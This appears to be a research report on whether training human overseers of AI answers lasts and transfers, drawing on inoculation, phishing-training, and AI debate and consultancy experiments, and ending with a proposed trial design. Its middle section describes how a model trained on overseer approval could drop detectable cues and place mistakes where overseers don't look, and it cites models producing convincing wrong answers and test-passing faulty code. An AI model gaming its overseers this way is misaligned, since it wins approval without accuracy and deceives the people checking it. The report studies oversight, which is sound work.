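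An employer could save time by having overseers open sources only when a traffic-light rating flags an answer as doubtful. If one answer in five were flagged, checking 1,000 answers would take about three and a half hours instead of 17. This would be worthwhile only if the flagged answers included most of the wrong ones. When the rating models make the same mistake as the AI they are rating, the light will be green and overseers won't open the source.

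## How long training lasts and whether it carries over

Researchers usually test trainees within minutes or days of a course, on material much like the lesson. Overseers have to use what they learned months later, on mistakes nobody foresaw, and often with a model the developer has since retrained. Any of these differences can erase the gains from training.

### Forgetting

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people in the US, that measured how quickly inoculation wears off. The inoculation was a text, the game Bad News or a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days, which was the same text, a five-minute version of the game or another video.

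The text stated the scientific consensus on climate change and warned about misinformation on the subject. Participants later read a misleading petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming (the correct answer is 97%). Among people who hadn't read the text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among those who had read it just before the petition, the average rose from 85% to 92%.

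The table shows the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations.

| Training | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. People forget most things this way, quickly at first and then more slowly.

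The game's effect was no longer distinguishable from chance after nine days. A small effect may have remained that the study was too small to detect, since dropouts left about 135 people in each group instead of the planned 220. The researchers also measured only how reliable players found misleading posts, so the effect that faded may have been partly general distrust of posts rather than skill at spotting misleading ones.

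The video made people better at telling manipulative posts from neutral versions of the same news, and about three-quarters of that gain remained after 29 days. According to the paper's discussion, the videos' effects lost significance within two weeks without a booster, but the 29-day figures from its last experiment contradict this.

The text's effect may have lasted longer than the game's because the text gave people the answer. Someone who remembers that nearly all climate scientists agree doesn't need to notice anything suspicious in the petition. A course for overseers, though, can't teach the answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

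Maertens and colleagues also tested whether the effects fade because people forget the lesson or lose the motivation to resist. Boosters improved people's scores on a quiz about the original lesson but did not reliably raise their motivation. A booster video that only repeated the warning about misinformation did little better than no booster, with an effect of 0.26 compared with 0.23. A video that repeated how to spot emotional language, without the warning, had an effect of 0.44. Across the experiments, people who remembered more of the lesson also resisted misinformation better, and motivation seemed to help mainly by improving memory.

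An employer who wants a course's effects to last should therefore repeat the instructions on what to check and how. A monthly email saying only that AI can be wrong resembles the booster that failed.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested how well prebunking (refuting rumours in advance) lasted through the 2024 US presidential election. Shortly before the vote, 5,432 registered voters read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot. Some received material refuting rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and the others received material on unrelated voting topics. Everyone then read two published articles that repeated such rumours, for example that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada.

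The prebunking lowered belief in the rumours immediately, and belief was still lower when 4,385 people answered again one to three weeks later, after the vote. It also raised trust in the election before the vote, which suggests it did not simply make people distrust everything. That gain was weaker after the vote, perhaps because people's trust then depended heavily on whether their side had won. Like the climate text, this material dealt with particular claims, so its lasting effect is weak evidence of how long a general skill lasts.

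### Mistakes the course didn't cover

Participants in Linegar's experiment also became less confident in some election rumours that their material hadn't mentioned, an effect inoculation researchers call cross-protection. However, the rumours all concerned election fraud, and an overseer's next mistake may have nothing in common with the examples in the course.

In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) looked for cross-protection among people who played Bad News online. In their first experiment, 1,216 players rated real social media posts before and after the game. Ratings fell by 0.37 standard deviations for seven misleading posts, six of which used techniques from the game, and by 0.10 standard deviations for two real news posts.

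The second experiment used false headlines that did not explicitly use any of the game's techniques. The 968 players' belief in these headlines fell by only 0.10 standard deviations. After the game, 54% of the ratings were below the previous average, compared with the 50% expected if the game had no effect. Belief in true headlines did not change on average.

Even this small gain is uncertain. Players rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and about half of them saw the sets in reverse order. Belief in false headlines fell with one order and stayed the same with the other. The study also had no comparison group that rated headlines twice without playing.

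Roozenbeek and colleagues did not test whether learning about one technique, such as conspiracy theories, protects people against another, such as impersonation. Their results suggest that training mostly protects people against the techniques they have learned.

### A 19-second video on Instagram

A field test seems to show a larger and much longer-lasting gain. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain, aged 18 to 34. Between one and ten days later, they asked some users whether a made-up headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of those who had watched at least half the video, 60% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

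The lasting gap is striking, but the test used only one headline, and it was manipulative. The video had used fearmongering as its example, so viewers may have picked that word because it was familiar. Testing a neutral headline, or one that used a false dilemma, would have shown whether they could tell the difference.

The comparison is also biased in the video's favour. Only about 12% of the people it reached watched enough to be counted, and only about 1% of those answered the question. People who watch a video about manipulation may already be more interested in the subject than those who scroll past. If the gain was real and everyone else learned nothing, the average gain across everyone reached would be between two and three percentage points.

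### Phishing training at a hospital

For years, employers have trained staff to recognize phishing emails, which pose as legitimate messages to get people to reveal a password or open a harmful link. Many companies send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this method at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, 19,789 employees received one fake email a month. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw an ordinary error page after clicking. On average, the click rate in the training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group.

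The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because people ignored the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Employees who completed static lessons showed no such benefit.

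An employer could make overseers finish their course, so these results may be too pessimistic about compulsory training. But the hospital also required a yearly security course, and employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those overdue to repeat it. Either the course taught them little that helped with these emails, or they forgot it within weeks. Earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review found that scores on security quizzes fell back to their original level within five months, and in one case within a month.

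The trial didn't measure how employees treated legitimate email, so it's unclear whether the training groups became slightly better at recognizing phishing or clicked on fewer links of every kind. The most successful fake email resembled a routine message from human resources, so an employee could avoid it by ignoring all such messages, including real ones.

Other large studies also found little or no benefit from training. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, found that voluntary lessons offered after a click did not help. In the training group, 801 employees fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. According to Ho and colleagues, a later experiment by the same team found small improvements, but lessons worked no better than emails warning of consequences for failing again. The benefit may come mostly from being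 reminded that phishing exists. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a large-scale reproduction, also found training ineffective.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed how 19,341 university employees responded to 17 simulated phishing emails. After clicking on one and seeing the lesson that followed, people were an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next, adjusting for their general tendency to click. The increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasion cues, even though a lesson about those cues should make people less likely to click.

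The increase also depended on the lesson's design. Pages that explained how to report an email, or how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the increase, while pages that marked the email's suspicious features made it slightly larger. The university did not assign the lessons at random, so differences between the emails could explain some of this.

### When the model learns from trained overseers

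The fake emails in these studies did not change in response to the training, but an AI model's arguments might if its developer trains it on the overseers' verdicts. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

Suppose a course teaches overseers to reject any answer that contains a statistic without a source. At first, 60% of the model's wrong answers and 20% of its correct ones contain such a statistic. Overseers who follow the rule therefore accept 40% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, so the course has made them fairly good at judging this model's answers.

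The developer then trains the model to win the overseers' approval. Overseers reject answers with unsourced statistics, whether right or wrong, so the model learns to leave them out until they appear in perhaps 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Overseers who still follow the rule now accept 95% of each, so their d′ is zero. If 70% of the answers were correct throughout, the approval rate has risen from 68% to 95% with no gain in accuracy.

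The model would probably drop the statistics before it became more accurate, because leaving out a statistic is usually easier than finding the right answer. The outcome could be better if the mistake were as easy to fix as the cue, or if the developer also rewarded the model for passing objective tests. If the developer didn't use the overseers' verdicts in training, they wouldn't push the model to drop statistics, although the next model could still have different habits.

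Nobody appears to have trained a model on the verdicts of trained overseers and then had the same overseers judge its new answers, but researchers have measured parts of this process. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to people who had not been trained to spot them, though critics dispute how general that result is. In Guo's attacker test, a model with information about which persuasion strategies go together wrote false claims that simulated readers found more believable.

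Phishing offers a rough comparison. At UC San Diego Health, 9.6% of recipients clicked on a fake message from the document-signing service DocuSign. The click rate for a fake email about vacation was 21 percentage points higher, a gap about 12 times the average reduction from training. The hospital didn't choose its emails to get past the training, but a real attacker could try several and keep the one that worked best. Training an AI on human approval similarly favors whatever arguments win approval.

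### Which lessons should survive

Lessons on surface cues, such as an odd tone or a missing source, are probably the least durable, because a model can drop the cues without changing its conclusion. Such lessons also did little for employees at UC San Diego Health, even though the phishing emails there had not been changed to avoid the cues. Lessons that highlighted the warning signs in the email a person had just clicked on had about the same small effect as general tips.

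Training on named techniques may stay useful somewhat longer. The video experiments showed that people can remember a single technique for at least a month, and the same technique can appear in many different wordings. But a model that loses approval for appealing to authority can switch to selective quotation, which its overseers may not have studied. Faults in reasoning are harder to replace without changing the argument, because a model that stops using false dichotomies needs either a better argument or a different bad one.

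Checking an answer's content should hold up best as the model changes, because rewording a false quotation can't make it appear in the source. But a model can still learn to make its mistakes where overseers don't look. In Wen's experiment, the trained model produced faulty programs that could pass every test a student wrote. If one of an answer's ten claims is false, overseers who always check the first two will miss it whenever it comes later. Overseers who check two at random will catch it 20% of the time wherever it is, provided each check is reliable.

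That advantage has been argued for but not measured, and people often skip checking. Most participants in Kim's experiment never opened a source, even though the links were on the screen. Clerc's pupils asked more follow-up questions two days after their workshop, but that is weak evidence of what they would do after six months.

Phishing researchers have responded to this problem by recommending protections that rely less on people's vigilance. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers recommend two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. A password manager compares the web address with the one it has stored, however convincing the email was. An employer could similarly require overseers to enter the page number of a quotation before approving an answer that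 relies on it. They would then have to look for the quotation even if they had forgotten their training and the answer seemed sound.

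## What overseers are told and taught in AI oversight experiments

Another way to rely less on an overseer's vigilance is to have a second AI look for faults in the first one's argument. Researchers have tested this on people who must reach a verdict knowing that an argument may be dishonest, which is close to an overseer's real job. The results depend heavily on what these judges know about the AI, how much they have practised and how the researchers chose them.

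### Consultancy and debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of a user choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The AI recommending Alaska objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The user might never have thought of the passport but can easily follow the exchange. Developers would train both systems to win, hoping that honesty is the best strategy because an opponent can expose a lie.

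Whether honesty is the best strategy in a debate between AI systems depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspect that debate would make good judges better, but that with poor judges the systems would learn to exploit prejudices and errors in reasoning. They therefore called for experiments on human judges, with people standing in for the AI systems if necessary. They asked whether practice, peer review or formal training could improve people's judging, and whether the improvement would carry over to new subjects.

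Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", an idea inspired by forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. However, forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, and usually nobody is trying to mislead them.

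Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenters assign. The answer is wrong half the time, and the judge can usually question the adviser before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human approval (RLHF). Consultancy is closer than debate to ordinary oversight, although few AI systems in use are wrong half the time or are told to defend their mistakes.

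A course that only made people warier would reduce false acceptances in consultancy but leave accuracy in debate unchanged. A suspicious judge in a consultancy rejects more answers, both wrong and correct. In a debate, exactly one of the two answers is correct, and a judge who distrusts both debaters still has to choose one.

### Judges with little time to read

Early experiments found no benefit from showing people arguments for both sides. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked 194 online workers two-option questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, giving them 90 seconds with each story. Sometimes they also saw quotations that human writers had chosen to support each answer, and sometimes the writers' arguments as well. After every question, the workers learned whether they had been right.

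For about half of the questions, the researchers had the strongest evidence that the wrong answer was tempting. On those questions, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone and 73% with the quotations. Adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further (72%).

Workers who answered at least 50 questions of one kind improved by about four percentage points. They improved about as much when they had no arguments to judge, so they had probably just become familiar with the task. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them. Those workers were no more accurate than the others.

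The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges learned after each question how large a bonus they had earned. They could also abstain, which at first paid best if they were less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% and told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

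| Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining pays below 60% certainty | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstaining pays below 75% certainty | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The new instructions made judges more cautious, reducing both wrong and correct answers by about seven points. When judges committed to an answer, they were right 83% of the time instead of 78%, but the effect of the instructions on this accuracy was not significant. Judges who saw no arguments did about as well under both payment schemes.

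### Judges who can't read the source

Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges so that they had to depend on the debaters' arguments. Judges saw only those arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges stated how probable each answer was and received a score that penalized confident mistakes. After each session, they learned the correct answer and filled in a form about what had happened.

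The researchers asked judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and did not tell them to punish lying. Judges still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though some honest debaters made false statements by mistake.

When humans argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 quoted the story much less than the human debaters and often repeated its quotations.

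Some of the judges' mistakes looked avoidable. Judges had stopped after one round or just after changing their minds in a third of the roughly 25 human debates they got wrong, so nobody could answer their final reasoning. Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training, which teaches people to match their confidence to their accuracy. They also note that requiring one more round would prevent judges from stopping too early.

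*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters and gave judges more preparation. The researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed with other judges and explained their decisions well. They avoided selecting judges by accuracy because real overseers often work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

The researchers told the judges to trust only quotations that software had matched to the story. The judges worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks while the researchers refined the procedure, then each judged 47 test questions without feedback. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, compared with 60% for people who had no help from an AI. Judges had the most trouble with consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Letting judges question the debaters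 made no difference to accuracy.

These are good results, but every judge in the test had been through the same training and selection, so the experiment can't show how much the training contributed or whether untrained people would have done as well.

### Claims on which people already have opinions

The judges in these reading experiments were asked about obscure science-fiction stories, so they had no reason to prefer one answer over another. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of its 68 American judges held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

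Judges gave an answer, went through three rounds with GPT-4o, and answered again. GPT-4o could cite reliable web pages and misinformation, and it was instructed to put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". Judges read guidelines on how to engage with the arguments but could not look at the sources.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). The researchers ran the debates after the consultancies and invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from having more careful and more practised judges. Before hearing any arguments, these judges were only slightly more accurate than the consultancy group, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

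Consultancy had a large effect that its average does not show. Before hearing the consultant, judges agreed with 62% of the correct positions and 39% of the wrong ones. Afterwards they agreed with 84% and 63%. The consultant made them more than 20 points likelier to accept a position, whether it was right or wrong, rather than making them distrust everything it said. Their ability to tell correct positions from wrong ones, measured by d′, barely changed, rising from about 0.6 to 0.7.

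Sceptics accepted 53% of the wrong positions and 82% of the correct ones, while judges with mainstream views accepted 71% and 86% respectively. Sceptics seem to have been better at telling right positions from wrong ones, at least on these claims, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance.

The table compares the consultancies for which separate results exist. For human consultants, the first percentage is estimated from the overall accuracy of 74%.

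| Experiment and consultant | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | about 88% | 40% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 84% | 63% | 0.7 | −0.7 |

GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, and they often caught it. But they also rejected a quarter of its correct answers, perhaps because it gave little evidence for them. GPT-4o misled people far more often, but the model wasn't the only difference between the experiments. Michael's judges had genuine quotations and feedback after every session, while Rahman's judges had only GPT-4o's account of its sources.

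### What it means to know that half the answers are wrong

When half the answers are wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is in the middle, at c = 0. A judge with a d′ of 1 would then accept 69% of the correct answers and 31% of the wrong ones.

Suppose the same judge then works with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The best c is now about −2.2, so the judge should accept over 99% of the correct answers and about 96% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers accepted has tripled, so the share measured in a consultancy experiment is a poor guide to the share to expect at work.

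People rarely adjust this fully, and two of the three sets of judges in the table leaned towards acceptance even though half the consultants were wrong. Still, a course could reduce false acceptances just by mentioning that half the test answers are wrong, or by including practice questions with the same proportion of wrong answers. An experiment on training has to give the untrained group the same information.

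Debate avoids this problem because judges know from the format that one of the two answers is wrong. But most overseers have to decide whether to accept a single AI's answer, and debate can't measure how readily people do that.

### A trial that would separate skill from suspicion

None of these five experiments randomly assigned some judges to training about persuasion and others to no such training. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned people to a briefing on persuasion strategies, but those people rated short claims instead of AI arguments. A trial for overseers could combine that briefing with a task like consultancy.

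Researchers would randomly assign overseers to a lesson on persuasive but wrong arguments or to an equally long lesson on a neutral topic, such as the history of computing. The neutral lesson would serve as a control, like the sham courses in lie-detection research. Researchers would tell both groups that about half the test answers are wrong, and both would earn the same for accepting a correct answer as for rejecting a wrong one.

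Irving and Askell recommend questions with plausible wrong answers and some facts that judges can check, but without accidental signs of dishonesty, such as the extra time people need to make up a lie. For each test question, the researchers could have one model write an argument for the correct answer and another for the wrong one, of equal length and with the same number of quotations. Half the overseers in each group would see the first argument and half the second, so a hard question would affect both kinds of answer equally.

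Researchers shouldn't keep only the wrong arguments that people find as convincing as the correct ones, because that would remove the differences overseers need to notice. They should also test some people on the questions without any arguments, to find out how much of the overseers' performance comes from prior knowledge.

The lesson and the test should cover different subjects. If trainees study misleading arguments about medicine and then judge answers about history, they can't succeed by remembering facts from the lesson. Testing them on answers from a different model would show whether they had learned to recognize only one model's habits. Overseers should get no feedback during the test, because feedback would train the control group too.

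The simplest result to report is the share of correct answers that people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Greater suspicion alone can widen this difference slightly, so the researchers should also collect confidence ratings and compare the areas under the ROC curves.

### How many overseers the trial needs

Suppose each overseer judges 10 correct and 10 wrong answers, and untrained overseers accept about 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. The researchers want to detect whether the gap widens by 5 points with training, for example if trained overseers accept 55% of the wrong answers and still accept 80% of the correct ones.

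Overseers' measured gaps will vary for two reasons. Some people are better judges than others, and here the standard deviation of their true gaps is 15 points. Luck also matters, because nobody's ability shows precisely in 20 answers. The variance of the measured gap is the sum of the two:

variance = 0.15² + (0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10) + (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10) = 0.0225 + 0.016 + 0.024 = 0.0625

This corresponds to a standard deviation of 25 points, five times the gain the researchers hope to find. The usual formula for comparing two groups then gives the number of people needed in each:

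people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ gain² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.0625 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 390

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the training does nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real (80% power).

Doubling the number of answers each person judges would lower the number of people needed to about 270 per group. The reduction is limited because more answers reduce only the part of the variance that comes from luck. Detecting a gain of 10 points would take only about 100 people per group. With 20 per group, roughly the number who judged in each of the studies by Michael and Khan, the trial could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 22 points, which would more than double the untrained group's gap.

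A trial with 390 people per group is large but feasible. If overseers took three minutes for each answer, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the test would last an hour. With a half-hour lesson, the trial would take about 1,200 hours of participants' time. Khan and colleagues' study of 21 judges took over a thousand hours.
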